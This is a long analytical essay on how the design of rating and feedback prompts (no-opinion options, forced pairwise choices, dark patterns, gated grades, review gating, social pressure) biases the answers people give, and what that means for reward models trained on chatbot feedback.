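Each half of the sample faced 19,240 questions in total. People without a "don't know" option skipped 10 of them. Those who had the option said "don't know" or skipped 2,868 times, or 15 per cent of the time. On whether to keep the federal estate tax, 38.5 per cent of them said they didn't know.

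So a visible "don't know" option identified many people without an opinion, while permission to skip identified almost none. One participant who had answered "don't know" about the estate tax was asked again without that option, and wrote to the researchers that the second answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

People who chose "don't know" may have been avoiding effort, or they may have had no opinion. Those who still gave an opinion when the option was available were more confident in it, especially on the estate tax. This doesn't settle the question, because people with weak but real opinions may also have chosen "don't know" to avoid effort. The answers of people who knew little about politics are better evidence. Without the option, they split almost evenly on the estate tax, as they would if many were guessing, but when it was available, only 39 per cent of those who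 gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. The answers of well-informed people barely changed.

The pattern didn't hold on capital gains tax, border security or vaccine mandates. On those issues, the option didn't move poorly informed people's answers away from an even split, perhaps because those without an opinion had relied on cues instead of guessing. Across all participants and issues, the option shifted the balance of opinion by only about one point, which could be chance. But on infrastructure and abortion, it reversed whether the well informed or the poorly informed appeared more supportive.

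A "no opinion" option can also hide real opinions. Elkjær and Wlezien cite Adam Berinsky, who found that people used "don't know" to avoid giving socially unacceptable answers on issues such as racial integration. A user who dislikes an AI's answer but feels awkward about criticising it might use a neutral button in the same way. One compromise is to let people skip a question but politely ask them once more to answer it. In a study that Décieux and colleagues describe, this approach produced the highest response rates, while a "prefer not to answer" option increased missing data and often made answers less reliable.

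### Two answers and no third button

Chat products raise the same issue when they show two responses and ask which is better. In *Stupid Feature*, a ChatGPT user complained that the two answers were nearly identical and preferred the buttons in Bard to the prompt. The post probably dates from around 2023, since Google renamed Bard to Gemini in February 2024. A second post, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, mentions GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Both posts quote the question "Which response do you prefer?", and neither mentions a button for "same" or "neither".

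David Young, whose iPad cut off the edges of both answers, could skip the comparison. He asked for a comment field where users could write "Both were too similar", and for a way to regenerate or combine the answers, which suggests that his version had no button for a tie. Users of Google's AI Studio can also skip comparisons. But a skipped comparison doesn't record that the user found both answers equally good or equally bad.

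Another user in the *Stupid Feature* thread asked ChatGPT to make a choice for them because they were indecisive. It gave two responses with different choices and asked which they preferred. They reloaded the page and regenerated the response, which once used up their message allowance.

These reports are anecdotes from people annoyed enough to post on a forum. Young's post shows that at least one person sometimes picks at random, but not how common this is. We can't estimate the rate for chat products from the survey experiments either, because their participants had agreed to answer questions and chatbot users generally haven't.

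### What a reward model learns from a tie

When two answers are equally good and users forced to choose pick at random, their votes still train a reward model correctly on average. Suppose the model currently gives A a 0.73 probability of winning. A vote for A then pulls the score difference up by 0.27, and a vote for B pulls it down by 0.73. Since the two votes are equally likely, the average pull is 0.23 downwards, towards equal scores. A "same" button, counted as half a win for each answer, would pull the difference down by 0.23 every time, giving the same average without the noise.

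If users must choose between two equally accurate and useful answers and don't pick at random, their choice depends on features such as length, tone and layout. If 60 per cent pick the longer answer, the Bradley–Terry model scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, even though users think the answers are equally good.

Adding a "same" button may not fix this if the developer discards the ties. Suppose three quarters of users press "same" and the rest still favour the longer answer by 60 to 40. If the developer trains only on those who chose, the longer answer keeps its full log-odds advantage of 0.41. If each tie counts as half a win for each answer, the longer answer's share falls to 52.5 per cent and its advantage to 0.10.

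A developer can also treat a tie as an outcome in its own right. The Rao–Kupper model, an extension of Bradley–Terry, does this with a threshold t, which sets how far apart two answers must be before people tend to notice a difference:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B − t)))

P(B preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_B − r_A − t)))

P(same) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

If t is 0, ties never happen and the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. In the example, 15 per cent of users choose the longer answer, 10 per cent choose the shorter one and 75 per cent press "same". Fitting the formula to these shares gives a threshold t of about 1.97 and a score advantage of 0.23 for the longer answer. So the same presses can produce an advantage of 0.41, 0.23 or 0.10, depending on how the developer handles the ties.

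Krosnick's objection applies here too. Some users would press "same" to avoid reading two long answers, even if careful reading would have given them a preference. Counting those presses as ties would understate the better answer's advantage. Showing the button to a random subset of users would help detect this. If most people who press it would have guessed without it, the remaining votes should favour the better answer more strongly than votes from users who never saw the button, at least on questions where the developer already knows which answer is correct.

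Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and has to choose between two wrong answers, "Sydney" and "Melbourne, I think". A vote for "Sydney" only raises that answer's score relative to the other one, so it doesn't teach the reward model that Sydney is correct. But if users often prefer the more confident of two wrong answers, the model may learn to reward confidence, including on questions where a correct answer is available.

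Users could press a "same" button for two good answers or two wrong ones, so it wouldn't reveal that both were wrong. A "both bad" button would, but a reward model trained only on comparisons can't use that information. A model that scores single responses, like the one Meta trained on hearts, could be trained on the press as a negative label for each answer. The user who wrote *Stupid Feature* wanted something similar. He preferred Bard's buttons for liking, disliking or modifying a response, which would have let him reject a wrong answer without endorsing another.

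## Prompts that interrupt, repeat or block further use

People open an app to book a train or write a letter, so a company that wants their opinion has to interrupt them. The company also decides how hard the prompt is to dismiss.

Dark patterns are interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. The designer Harry Brignull coined the phrase in 2009, and Colin Gray and colleagues sorted the designs into types in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (2018). Two of their types, nagging and forced action, apply to feedback prompts. An app that nags might ask the user to turn on notifications, offer only "Yes" and "Not Now" as answers, and ask again two weeks after the user picks "Not Now". Forced action makes people do one thing to get another, as when a prompt blocks further use until the user answers it.

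### Saying yes to get past a screen

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2019) measured how often such designs change what people choose. The researchers recruited 1,963 American adults for what looked like a survey about privacy. At the end, participants read that they had been signed up for an identity-theft protection plan, free for six months and then $2.99 or $8.99 a month. The plan didn't exist, but the researchers wanted participants to believe their own money was at stake.

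The software randomly varied how hard it was to decline. One group saw only "Accept" and "Decline". A second group, under mild pressure, saw "Accept and continue (recommended)" already selected, with "Other options" as the only alternative. People who chose that had to click a statement that they did not want to protect their data, then pick a reason for declining from a list of mostly embarrassing ones. The aggressive version added as many as three pages about identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown, and a trick question in which "No, cancel" meant accepting the plan.

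| | No pressure | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11.3% | 25.8% | 41.9% |
| Quit during the prompts | – | 9 people | 65 people |
| Wrote an angry comment afterwards | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Since the offer was the same in every group, these figures show roughly how many acceptances the prompts produced. If everyone who would accept freely also accepts under pressure, only 44 per cent of the acceptances under mild pressure, and 27 per cent of those under aggressive pressure, came from people who would have accepted anyway. β, the share of unwilling people who say yes regardless, was about 0.16 under mild pressure and 0.35 under aggressive pressure. (The acceptance rates leave out people who quit. Counting them as refusals lowers the aggressive figure for β to about 0.29.)

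Much of the effect came from the opening screen, where the pre-selected button and the lack of a "Decline" option nearly doubled acceptance by themselves. Luguri and Strahilevitz suspect that some people recognised this kind of design and gave in early to save time. Tripling the monthly fee did not significantly change how many people accepted.

Aggressive pressure also made people angrier, but only those who declined. People who accepted were in about the same mood whichever version they had seen. The comparison isn't clean, because about two thirds of those who accepted under aggressive pressure did so on the opening screen and never saw the countdowns, while everyone who declined had to sit through them. Still, it suggests that complaints are a poor guide to the damage a prompt does, since the angry people had recorded the answer they wanted, while those who gave in had a wrong answer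 recorded but little to complain about.

### Banners that come back

Cookie banners resemble feedback prompts more closely than a sales pitch does. They interrupt people who came for something else, and most visitors have little at stake. In a field experiment with 40 people, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) found that removing the "reject" button from a banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. They found no effect from blocking the rest of the page until the person answered. With so few participants, a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed, but removing the button clearly mattered more.

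Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024), in *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, ran a larger experiment during people's ordinary browsing. Participants installed a browser extension that showed them cookie banners in one of six designs, chosen at random. The extension then tried to carry out their choices. With a neutral design, participants accepted all cookies 55 per cent of the time. Hiding the "reject" button behind an extra click lowered the probability of rejecting by 9.4 per cent in ordinary browsing and by 17.1 per cent on sites the researchers had asked people to visit. Changing the order or colour of the buttons had much smaller effects, at most about 3 per cent.

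The extension also varied how often banners appeared. For a week, half the participants could get at most one every ten minutes and the other half at most one an hour. The first group saw 76 per cent more banners, but the two groups' choices did not differ. As the week went on, participants became more likely to close the banner without choosing anything, regardless of how many they had seen.

Each banner came from a different website, so this isn't quite a test of nagging, which repeats a request the person has already refused. Luguri and Strahilevitz's three information pages come nearer, since only people who had already tried to decline saw them. Those pages produced 19 per cent of the acceptances under aggressive pressure, but they also made people wait, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from repetition.

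When someone closed the banner by pressing the "x", the extension recorded nothing and left the site's cookie settings alone, but 60 per cent of participants believed that pressing it rejected all cookies. A chatbot user who closes a rating box in disgust may also believe they have given a negative answer.

### From purchases and consent to ratings

These experiments recorded whether people bought a product or agreed to share data, and none measured ratings. Buying a product or sharing data is a different decision from judging an answer one has just read.

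People may give in more easily when the prompt asks for a rating. Participants in the identity-theft experiment gave in even when they thought they might have to pay later. An insincere thumbs-up costs users nothing, and they may well press it if it closes the box a few seconds sooner.

The main reason for caution is that sales and consent prompts are designed to get a yes, while many rating prompts are designed only to get an answer. If "good" and "bad" are equally quick to press, a user who wants to get past the prompt can press either one, so the pressure adds ratings but not necessarily approval. In that case, the closest equivalent to hiding "reject" is hiding "dismiss", which would collect more ratings from people with nothing to report. Where a prompt does make disapproving slower, the cookie experiments suggest that the extra step would affect ratings more than a brightly coloured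 thumbs-up.

People may also be harder to sway about something they have just experienced. Few visitors have a settled view on a website's cookies, but someone whose assistant has deleted the wrong file already has an opinion of it. So we can use the evidence to predict which designs distort answers most, but we need experiments on ratings to measure the size of the distortion.

### Grades in exchange for ratings

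Some universities withhold grades until students have evaluated their courses. This is the closest documented case to a prompt that blocks further use until the user gives a rating, since students must fill in a form to get something they want and the university already has.

The medical school of the Lebanese American University introduced such a gate in 2015. Until then, third-year students could choose whether to evaluate each clerkship, a period of training in one area of medicine. In *Voluntary vs. compulsory student evaluation of clerkships*, Aoun Bahous, Salameh and colleagues (2018) compared the last class that had this choice with the first class required to evaluate, each with 49 students.

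| | Voluntary | Required to get the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 56% | 100% |
| Average rating out of 65 | 53.2 | 52.9 |
| Forms with a written comment | 22.9% | 24.6% |

The gate almost doubled the response rate, but the average rating stayed about the same. If the students who would have answered anyway still gave 53.2 on average, the rest must have given about 52.5. Ratings differed significantly in only one of the seven clerkships, obstetrics and gynaecology, where they were lower under the gate. With seven comparisons, that difference may be due to chance. The two classes were also different students taught in different years, and a real change of one or two points in the average would have been hard to detect.

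The average ratings didn't show how carelessly many students had filled in the form. In December 2015, Aoun Bahous and colleagues added the nonsensical statement "The clerkship helped me in my application to the bank" to the middle of it. Of the 43 students who received it, 14 agreed or strongly agreed. In a follow-up survey, the class confirmed that those who agreed hadn't been paying attention. These 14 gave somewhat lower ratings than their classmates, but the difference wasn't significant, so there is no sign that inattention inflated the scores.

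A standard reliability check didn't reveal the problem either. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently answers to the different items on a form go together, was about 0.94 for both attentive and inattentive students. It can be high for inattentive students because those who tick the same box all the way down the page give perfectly consistent answers.

A rough calculation suggests that the gate may have reduced the information the school received. Suppose every volunteer answers carefully and the inattentive third of a compulsory class answers at random. Among 100 students, the voluntary system collects 56 careful answers. The compulsory system collects 100 answers, but by the earlier (1 − λ)² rule for random answers, they are worth only about 45 careful ones. But Aoun Bahous and colleagues never put the bank statement on the voluntary form, so some volunteers may have been just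 as inattentive, which would make the gate compare better. The gate would also help if the students who normally stay silent held different opinions, since more answers from volunteers would not reveal them.

Other universities have used weaker pressure. A committee report to the University of Kentucky Senate (2016) set out a system in which students who skipped an evaluation would get their grade eight days late. The Learning Scientists' *Incentives for Course Evaluations* (2017) describes an experiment by Sundstrom and colleagues, who offered an incentive to respond in randomly chosen sections of a course. About 85 per cent of students responded in those sections, against about 25 per cent in the others, and overall ratings of the instructors did not differ significantly. Because of the random assignment, this is better evidence than the Lebanese comparison that a much higher response rate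 can leave the average unchanged. But students who ignored the request lost only a bonus, so the experiment is less informative about gates.

Yale's gate lets students see their grades once they have either filled in the evaluation form or indicated that they want to skip it. In the winter of 2023–24, a fault let students see their grades without doing either. Yale Daily News' *Error allows students to see grades without evaluating courses* reports that response rates in five large departments fell below those of the previous three semesters, although there had been a smaller dip a year earlier. The registrar told the paper that overall response rates were not significantly affected but couldn't share the figures. One student said he had seen his grades, noticed that nobody had asked him for an evaluation, and so hadn't written one. The gate may have worked mainly as a reminder for students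 like him.

The University of Minnesota Medical School made evaluations compulsory in 2022 but gave every form an "Opt Out" button, and pressing it met the requirement. Students who ignored the form had to meet an assistant dean, who explained why evaluations mattered. Gauer, Martin and Martin LaPlant (2025) report in *Improving Course Evaluation Response Rates* that 97 per cent of forms came back in the first semester and 94 per cent contained an actual evaluation. Before the change, the response rate was about half. They also report no decline in the quality of the feedback, but they give no measurements of it and leave the question to future research.

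Only about 3 per cent of students used Minnesota's opt-out button, far fewer than the 15 per cent of answers that were "don't know" or blank in Elkjær and Wlezien's survey. Medical students who have just finished a course probably have an opinion of it. The school had also told them that giving feedback was part of being a professional, which may have made opting out feel like shirking. Either way, the school kept nearly all of its responses while allowing students to refuse.

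### Asking only the people who are happy

A company can also raise its ratings by choosing whom to ask. In review gating, the company first asks users whether they are enjoying the app, then sends those who tap "yes" to the public rating page and those who tap "no" to a private feedback form.

Review gating can raise an app's public score even if every rating is sincere. Suppose an app has 600 satisfied and 400 dissatisfied users, and a tenth of each group would leave a public rating if asked in the same way. The app would get 60 good ratings and 40 bad ones. If review gating diverts 36 of the 40 unhappy raters to a private form, the public score rises from 60 to 94 per cent positive without anyone changing their mind or feeling pushed to praise the app.

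App stores and regulators restrict the practice. Google's policy for reviews on Maps prohibits businesses from discouraging negative reviews or asking only for positive ones. Under Google's guidelines for its built-in Android rating prompt, developers should not ask beforehand whether the user likes the app. Apple requires developers to use its own prompt for App Store reviews, which a user sees at most three times a year per app. Apple also prohibits developers from making people rate an app in order to use it, which would be a gate in the sense used here.

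The US Federal Trade Commission addressed review gating in its 2023 endorsement guides. In one example, a seller asks customers for feedback and then invites only the very pleased ones to post reviews. The Commission says this may be unfair or deceptive if it makes the published reviews substantially more positive than they would otherwise have been.

These rules are meant to protect people who read public reviews. They don't generally cover ratings that an AI company collects inside its own product and doesn't publish. A chatbot that asked for a rating only after the user had typed "thanks" would filter its feedback in much the same way, and a reward model's training data would then contain few examples of failure.

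### How AI products ask

Some AI products have nearly the opposite problem to a gate, because their feedback buttons are so hard to find that few people will feel pressured by them. Among the 32 products with feedback tools that Frik and colleagues inspected, some showed the buttons only when the user hovered over a response or held a finger on it, and others put them inside a menu.

The products almost always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. Some took only negative feedback in their phone version but both kinds on the web. A vote typically led to a list of possible problems, a comment box or both.

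These differences can push approval in either direction. If a product has no button for praise, satisfied users can't record their opinion, whereas a longer form after a thumbs-down discourages criticism. Some of the eBay users who tried the researchers' prototype hadn't expected a request for details when they pressed a thumb. An unexpected form can't deter someone from voting the first time, but it may the next time. If the product stores the vote only when the user submits the form, rather than at the first press, anyone who presses thumbs-down and then gives up on the form isn't counted as dissatisfied.

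Frik and colleagues also found forms that submitted an answer as soon as the user clicked an option, with no chance to confirm it. This saves a step, but the form also records accidental clicks as opinions.

### A reply mistaken for a rating

Claude Code's question "How is Claude doing this session?" had a more serious version of this fault. The blog post *Disable “How is Claude doing this session” feedback prompts in Claude Code* describes the question as appearing "mid-flow".

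Until June 2026, the survey could record a single-digit reply as a rating of the session if the user typed it just after Claude had finished a turn. For example, if Claude listed three ways to repair a program and the user typed "2" to pick the second, the survey could have recorded the 2 as a session rating. The release notes on GitHub list the fault as fixed in version 2.1.179 but don't give the number of ratings affected.

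Such errors can be systematic. People reply with a single digit mostly when they have just seen a numbered list, so a version of the model that offered more lists would collect more accidental ratings. If users tended to pick the first suggestion, those ratings would cluster on the score that 1 stood for. Two versions that satisfied users equally could then get different scores.

Since Anthropic's terms rule out training on answers to this survey, the likely damage was to the company's picture of how satisfied users were.

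Users can avoid the survey fairly easily. It is on by default, but Anthropic's documentation describes a "Dismiss" option and settings that make the question less frequent or turn it off. After the rating, users may see a separate request to share a transcript of the session, with a "Don't ask again" button that prevents nagging if the tool honours the choice.

Some people distrust the question anyway. *Assume that “How is Claude doing this session?” is a privacy loophole* is by a user who never presses the thumbs in ChatGPT, because doing so may allow OpenAI to train on the whole conversation, and who suspected that Claude's survey worked similarly. According to Anthropic, the rating prompt collects only the rating. But a user who believes otherwise has a reason not to answer at all, whether with praise or criticism.

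### Voting to see the names

On the comparison site Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which is a small reward for voting and a mild restriction on anyone who doesn't. Hiding the names prevents people from voting for a famous brand, but it also means that someone who is curious about the names has to vote to find out, even if they don't care which answer is better.

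Visitors without a preference can vote honestly, because besides a button for each answer, the site has offered "tie" and, since April 2023, "both are bad". But pressing a button at random reveals the names just as quickly.

Nobody knows how many votes are careless in this way. Zhao and colleagues found no research on what motivates the site's voters, so they assumed a share and simulated the effect. Smaller shares of random votes had less effect than the 10 per cent described earlier. At 5 per cent, all three models they followed moved by only one or two places. At 1 per cent, one model fell two places and the others did not move. The site's defences, such as bot detection and a daily limit on votes from one internet address, do little to stop a bored person from voting carelessly.

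Rankings near the top can be so close that the first place a company advertises may depend on very few people. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) showed that removing three in every 100,000 votes can be enough to change the top rankings. Those votes were chosen because removing them has the most effect, so the same number of careless votes scattered at random would usually do much less.

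Arena's records offer some evidence on whether voters became more careless over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. If more and more visitors had pressed buttons at random to see the names, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner would have fallen towards half. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, that share showed no trend. A constant level of carelessness would also produce no trend, so the result can't be used to estimate how common careless voting was.

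The share of "both are bad" votes did change, rising by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of unchanged models. The rise came from a variety of voters and appeared in every major language. Chen and colleagues think people had grown used to better AI and expected more. Fatigue is another possible reason, since someone tired of comparing answers might reject both to see the models' names, but voters who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, before the site had much chance to tire them.

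Voters' rising standards almost exactly offset the models' improvement across the whole site, where newer models kept replacing older ones. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 per cent against one from May 2023, where 50 per cent would mean the two were equal. Yet voters rejected both answers 19.4 per cent of the time at the start of the period and 20.6 per cent at the end. A developer who pooled those verdicts to train a model that scores single responses would be mixing two standards, and an answer that passed in 2023 might carry the same label as a much better one from 2024.

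## Ratings that carry a social cost between people

Someone who rejects both answers on Arena offends nobody, but other ratings are about a person or are read by one. A guest who has eaten breakfast with the host every morning may find it hard to write that the room smelled of damp. A bad rating can embarrass the person who gives it, harm the person it's about, or provoke that person to retaliate. Survey researchers and economists have measured all three effects, mostly by comparing the answers people give when others can see them with the answers they give in private.

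### Answers to an interviewer

People describe themselves more favourably to an interviewer than on a web form. ICMA's *Social Desirability Bias and Mode Effect* reports a Pew Research Center comparison in which satisfaction with family life was 18 percentage points higher by phone than online. We can't tell from this gap which answers were closer to the truth. People may have overstated their satisfaction by phone, or they may have been gloomier alone at a screen.

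In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) surveyed recent university graduates and compared their answers with the university's records. They randomly assigned the graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form, and asked about good and bad parts of their academic history. The graduates admitted more unflattering facts on the web than to the interviewer, and their web answers matched the records better. The automated system came in between. So the interviewer made the answers less accurate. The records also let the researchers separate false answers from differences in who responded.

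No record can show what someone really thinks of a chatbot's answer, so we have to infer the error in their rating from how ratings change with the setting. *The Interdependence of Determinants for the Strength and Direction of Social Desirability* (2007), a paper on surveys about racial attitudes, proposes that people slant their answers only if they want approval, their answers are not private, and they have a clear idea of which answer others would like to hear. On this account, a pupil who rates a maths app by a show of hands, in front of the teacher who chose it, is under pressure to praise it. The same pupil rating the app alone at home may want the teacher's approval just as much, but has less reason to slant the answer.

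### The price of saying no at the door

Charity collectors, like survey interviewers, rely on people finding it hard to refuse. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) put a monetary value on that difficulty.

A door-to-door collector can't tell whether a $5 donation came from a keen supporter or from someone who couldn't think how to refuse. If they knew the collector was coming, the supporter would try to be in, while the reluctant giver would go out or ignore the bell. If most giving is willing, a warning should therefore increase donations, and an easy way to avoid the visit should make no difference. If most giving comes from pressure, a warning should reduce donations, and an easy way to avoid the visit should reduce them further.

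The economists tested this on 7,668 households in well-off towns around Chicago in 2008. Student collectors asked for money for one of two charities, a well-liked local children's hospital or a hurricane research centre in another state. One group of households had no warning. A second found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third got the same flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed, and collectors skipped the homes that ticked it. About a tenth of this group ticked the box.

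| | No warning | Change with flyer | Change with flyer and opt-out box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the door | 41% | −3.9 points | −9.7 points |
| Gave anything | 6.3% | −0.1 points | −2.0 points |
| Gave $10 or less | 4.1% | −0.3 points | −1.9 points |
| Gave more than $10 | 2.2% | +0.2 points | 0.0 points |

With the plain flyer, fewer people answered the door, but the number who gave hardly changed. DellaVigna and colleagues think the flyer drew in about as many willing givers as it drove away reluctant ones. Adding an opt-out box made it much easier to avoid being asked but no easier to be at home, and the number of gifts fell by nearly a third. Almost all the lost gifts were small. That fits their model, in which the discomfort of refusing shrinks as the gift grows and disappears at $10, so a reluctant giver has no reason to give more than that.

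Other explanations fit less well. If the flyer had made the charities look second-rate, large gifts should have fallen too. If willing donors had ticked the box because they disliked doorstep conversations, some would have given by post or online, but only one household did.

The drop in giving is less certain than the drop in door-opening. Only 1,070 households got the opt-out box, and about 55 of them gave. In the raw figures for the hospital, giving was higher with the box than without a warning. It is lower only after adjustments for the collector, date and place, which are reasonable because the team ran different versions at different times of year. Even then, the drop for the hospital alone isn't statistically significant, though the drop for both charities together is.

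To express the discomfort in dollars, the team needed to measure how strongly money draws people to the door. They sent surveyors to about 11,900 other households, with flyers offering $0, $5 or $10 for answering a few minutes of questions. From the combined data, they estimated that about a third of households noticed the flyer and that, for someone who did, each dollar at stake changes the chance of opening the door by about 4 percentage points.

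The estimated discomfort of refusing the hospital was $3.75. Someone who intended to refuse would therefore open the door about 15 percentage points less often after noticing the flyer (4 × 3.75), or 5 points less often averaged over those who noticed it and those who didn't. The estimate for refusing the research centre was $1.44, only just distinguishable from zero. The model also implies about half the donors would have preferred to avoid the visit. The hospital campaign raised 24 cents per household after the collectors' wages and left the average household $1.10 worse off.

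Refusing the survey caused the most discomfort, valued at $6.20, even though the surveyors wanted only answers. But they asked in person. In their short account for Oxford University Press (2012), the economists expect their results to extend to telephone appeals and charity banquets, but less to requests by post. A rating box on a screen is more like a letter, because nobody stands there waiting for the reply.

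The method carries over more easily than the dollar figures. A company could show some users a rating prompt with a clear "dismiss" button and others the same prompt without one. Some satisfied users would dismiss the prompt just because they couldn't be bothered to answer, so the fall in approvals alone doesn't measure pressure. Comparing it with the fall in disapprovals offers a rough check. If indifference is about equally common among satisfied and dissatisfied users, it should reduce both kinds of answer by the same proportion. A steeper fall in approvals would then suggest that some of them were reluctant.

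### Good ratings for workers nobody wants back

Online marketplaces ask buyers to rate sellers in public, often after the two have worked together for weeks. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large site where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and data entry. Freelancers' average rating rose from 3.74 stars out of 5 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33 to 85 per cent.

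To test whether ratings rose because the freelancers had improved, the researchers compared the stars with employers' written comments. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the stars from the words, then applied it to later ones. The comments became warmer, but not nearly enough to explain the higher ratings, and the researchers attribute more than half of the rise over six years to falling standards. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. If the comments had also become too kind, falling standards would account for even more of the rise.

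For a time, the site also asked employers for a private rating, which neither the freelancer nor future employers could see. Private ratings fell over this period while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said in private that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4 per cent gave four or five stars in public. Almost no employers rated a freelancer well in private and badly in public.

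If we treat the private answer as the sincere opinion and four stars as approval, β (the share of dissatisfied people who approve) is about 0.28 and α (the share of satisfied people who approve) is close to 1. A good public rating then multiplies the odds that the employer was satisfied by about 3.5. This may overstate how informative public ratings are, because employers who would "definitely not" rehire someone are the most dissatisfied, and mildly disappointed employers are probably even more willing to give a good rating.

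Employers might have feared the freelancer's reaction, or they might have wanted to avoid hurting the freelancer's livelihood. The site already prevented revenge ratings by revealing both sides' ratings at the same time, but an angry freelancer could still complain or refuse to help with unfinished work. A policy change after ten months helped to separate the two motives. The site began to show future employers each freelancer's average private rating, calculated over batches so that the freelancer normally couldn't tell who had given which score. This gave employers a new reason to be generous in private if they wanted to protect the freelancer's prospects, but not if they feared only the freelancer's reaction.

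The private ratings began to rise as soon as they had consequences, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. So to stay frank, employers needed both anonymity and the belief that a low score would do no harm.

This also explains why ratings kept rising, whereas a constant reluctance to criticise would only have kept them high. When most freelancers have 3 or 4 stars, a 3 is unremarkable. As employers round up, a 3 becomes rarer and more damaging, so the next employer feels worse about giving it and rounds up too. Filippas and colleagues found rising ratings in four other marketplaces. They suggest that inflation is weaker where the two sides have less personal contact, as when shoppers rate products on Amazon.

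Inflated ratings can still be useful. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) models eBay's ratings and estimates that after 25 transactions, buyers could identify a seller's type with more than 95 per cent accuracy, even though the ratings were biased. We would expect this if dissatisfied buyers withhold bad ratings from all sellers about equally. Comparing ratings from different years is riskier because the average can change. A freelancer with 4.5 stars was well above average in 2007 but below average in 2016.

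### Hiding reviews until both sides have written

On some sites, the person being rated can also rate the rater. *Bias and Reciprocity in Online Reviews* (Fradkin, Grewal and colleagues, 2015) describes earlier research which found that when eBay buyers and sellers could rate each other, sellers answered more than 20 per cent of buyers' negative reviews with a negative review of their own. A buyer who expected this had a reason to say nothing, or to praise the seller in the hope of praise in return. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels) reports that this reciprocity distorted feedback in laboratory markets, and that changing how feedback reached the other side made it more accurate.

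Airbnb tested one such change in May and June 2014. Until then, the site published each review immediately, so whoever wrote second could respond to the first. In the experiment, it kept doing this for some randomly chosen hosts and their guests, while for others it hid each review until both sides had written or 14 days had passed. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports the effect on what guests wrote, and the 2015 paper, an earlier version of the study, reports the review rates.

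| | Published at once | Hidden until both had written |
|---|---|---|
| Guests who wrote a review | 67% | 69% |
| Hosts who wrote a review | 72% | 79% |
| Guests' reviews with five stars | 74% | 73% |
| Guests' reviews with negative text | 13% | 14% |

*Tit for Tat* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) found real but small effects on Airbnb, where the average rating from guests fell by only 0.25 per cent, or about a hundredth of a star. The earlier laboratory work had found a much larger fall in top ratings, of 7.7 percentage points, and that hiding reviews made people write fewer of them. Airbnb users wrote more, partly because they were curious about what the other side had written and had to submit a review to find out early.

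The average changed little, partly because two larger changes offset each other. Guests gave fewer five-star ratings, as we would expect if fear of retaliation had kept them from criticising hosts. They also gave 31 per cent fewer one-star ratings, because guests who couldn't see a host's criticism couldn't retaliate with an unfairly low rating.

The averages also changed little because few people had anything to complain about. When asked anonymously, 97 per cent of guests who wrote a review recommended the place where they stayed, and 99 per cent of hosts recommended their guest. Among the few hosts who reviewed first and did not recommend their guest, hiding the reviews raised the share who wrote something negative by 12 percentage points.

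Fradkin and colleagues found no reduction in adverse selection when reviews became more honest. Adverse selection here means that poor listings get bookings because guests can't tell them from good ones. The one-point shift in five-star ratings may have been too small to change which places guests chose.

### Kindness that depends on who is rated

Most of the gap between public and anonymous opinion remained after Airbnb hid reviews so that no one could retaliate. Guests who didn't recommend a place still gave it four or five stars 20 per cent of the time and wrote nothing negative 33 per cent of the time. When Airbnb asked guests why they hadn't written a review, they often mentioned the host's feelings or reputation. One said, "I liked the host so felt bad telling him more of the issues."

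If guests were equally kind to every host, the best hosts would still get the highest ratings. The 2015 paper used two comparisons to test whether guests are equally kind. Some hosts let a whole property on some dates and only a room in it on others. Guests who rent a room are more likely to share a kitchen with the host and get to know them. Among guests who privately did not recommend their stay, those who had rented the whole property were 4.6 percentage points less likely to give it four or five stars than those who had rented a room at the same address. Among guests who did recommend it, the two groups' ratings were almost the same.

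The second comparison followed the same listing as its owner went from being a casual host to having more than three listings. Hosts with that many listings probably spend less time with each guest. After the change, guests who didn't recommend the listing were 3.2 points less likely to give it a high rating. Satisfied guests' ratings again barely changed.

Contact with the host raised β but did not change α, as in the warm assistant example. However, neither comparison included observations of conversations between guests and hosts. A yes-or-no recommendation is also a coarse measure of opinion. Two guests who both answer "no" may have had stays of different quality, so some of the extra stars may have been deserved.

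The other social pressures differ in how much they favour one side. In the charity experiment, the opt-out box lowered the share of donors by about two percentage points for both the hospital and the research centre. Pressure had therefore added about as many donors to each, and counting donors would have ranked the two charities in the same order with or without it. But the estimated discomfort of refusing was much greater for the hospital, so we can't assume that pressure will always affect both sides equally.

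Raters' fear of retaliation protects whoever is most able or willing to retaliate. On the old eBay, an aggressive seller could collect fewer complaints than a gentle one who treated buyers equally well. Ratings can also shift over time. Rating inflation favours whoever was rated most recently, but Arena's voters became harsher over time, so we can't assume which way standards will drift.

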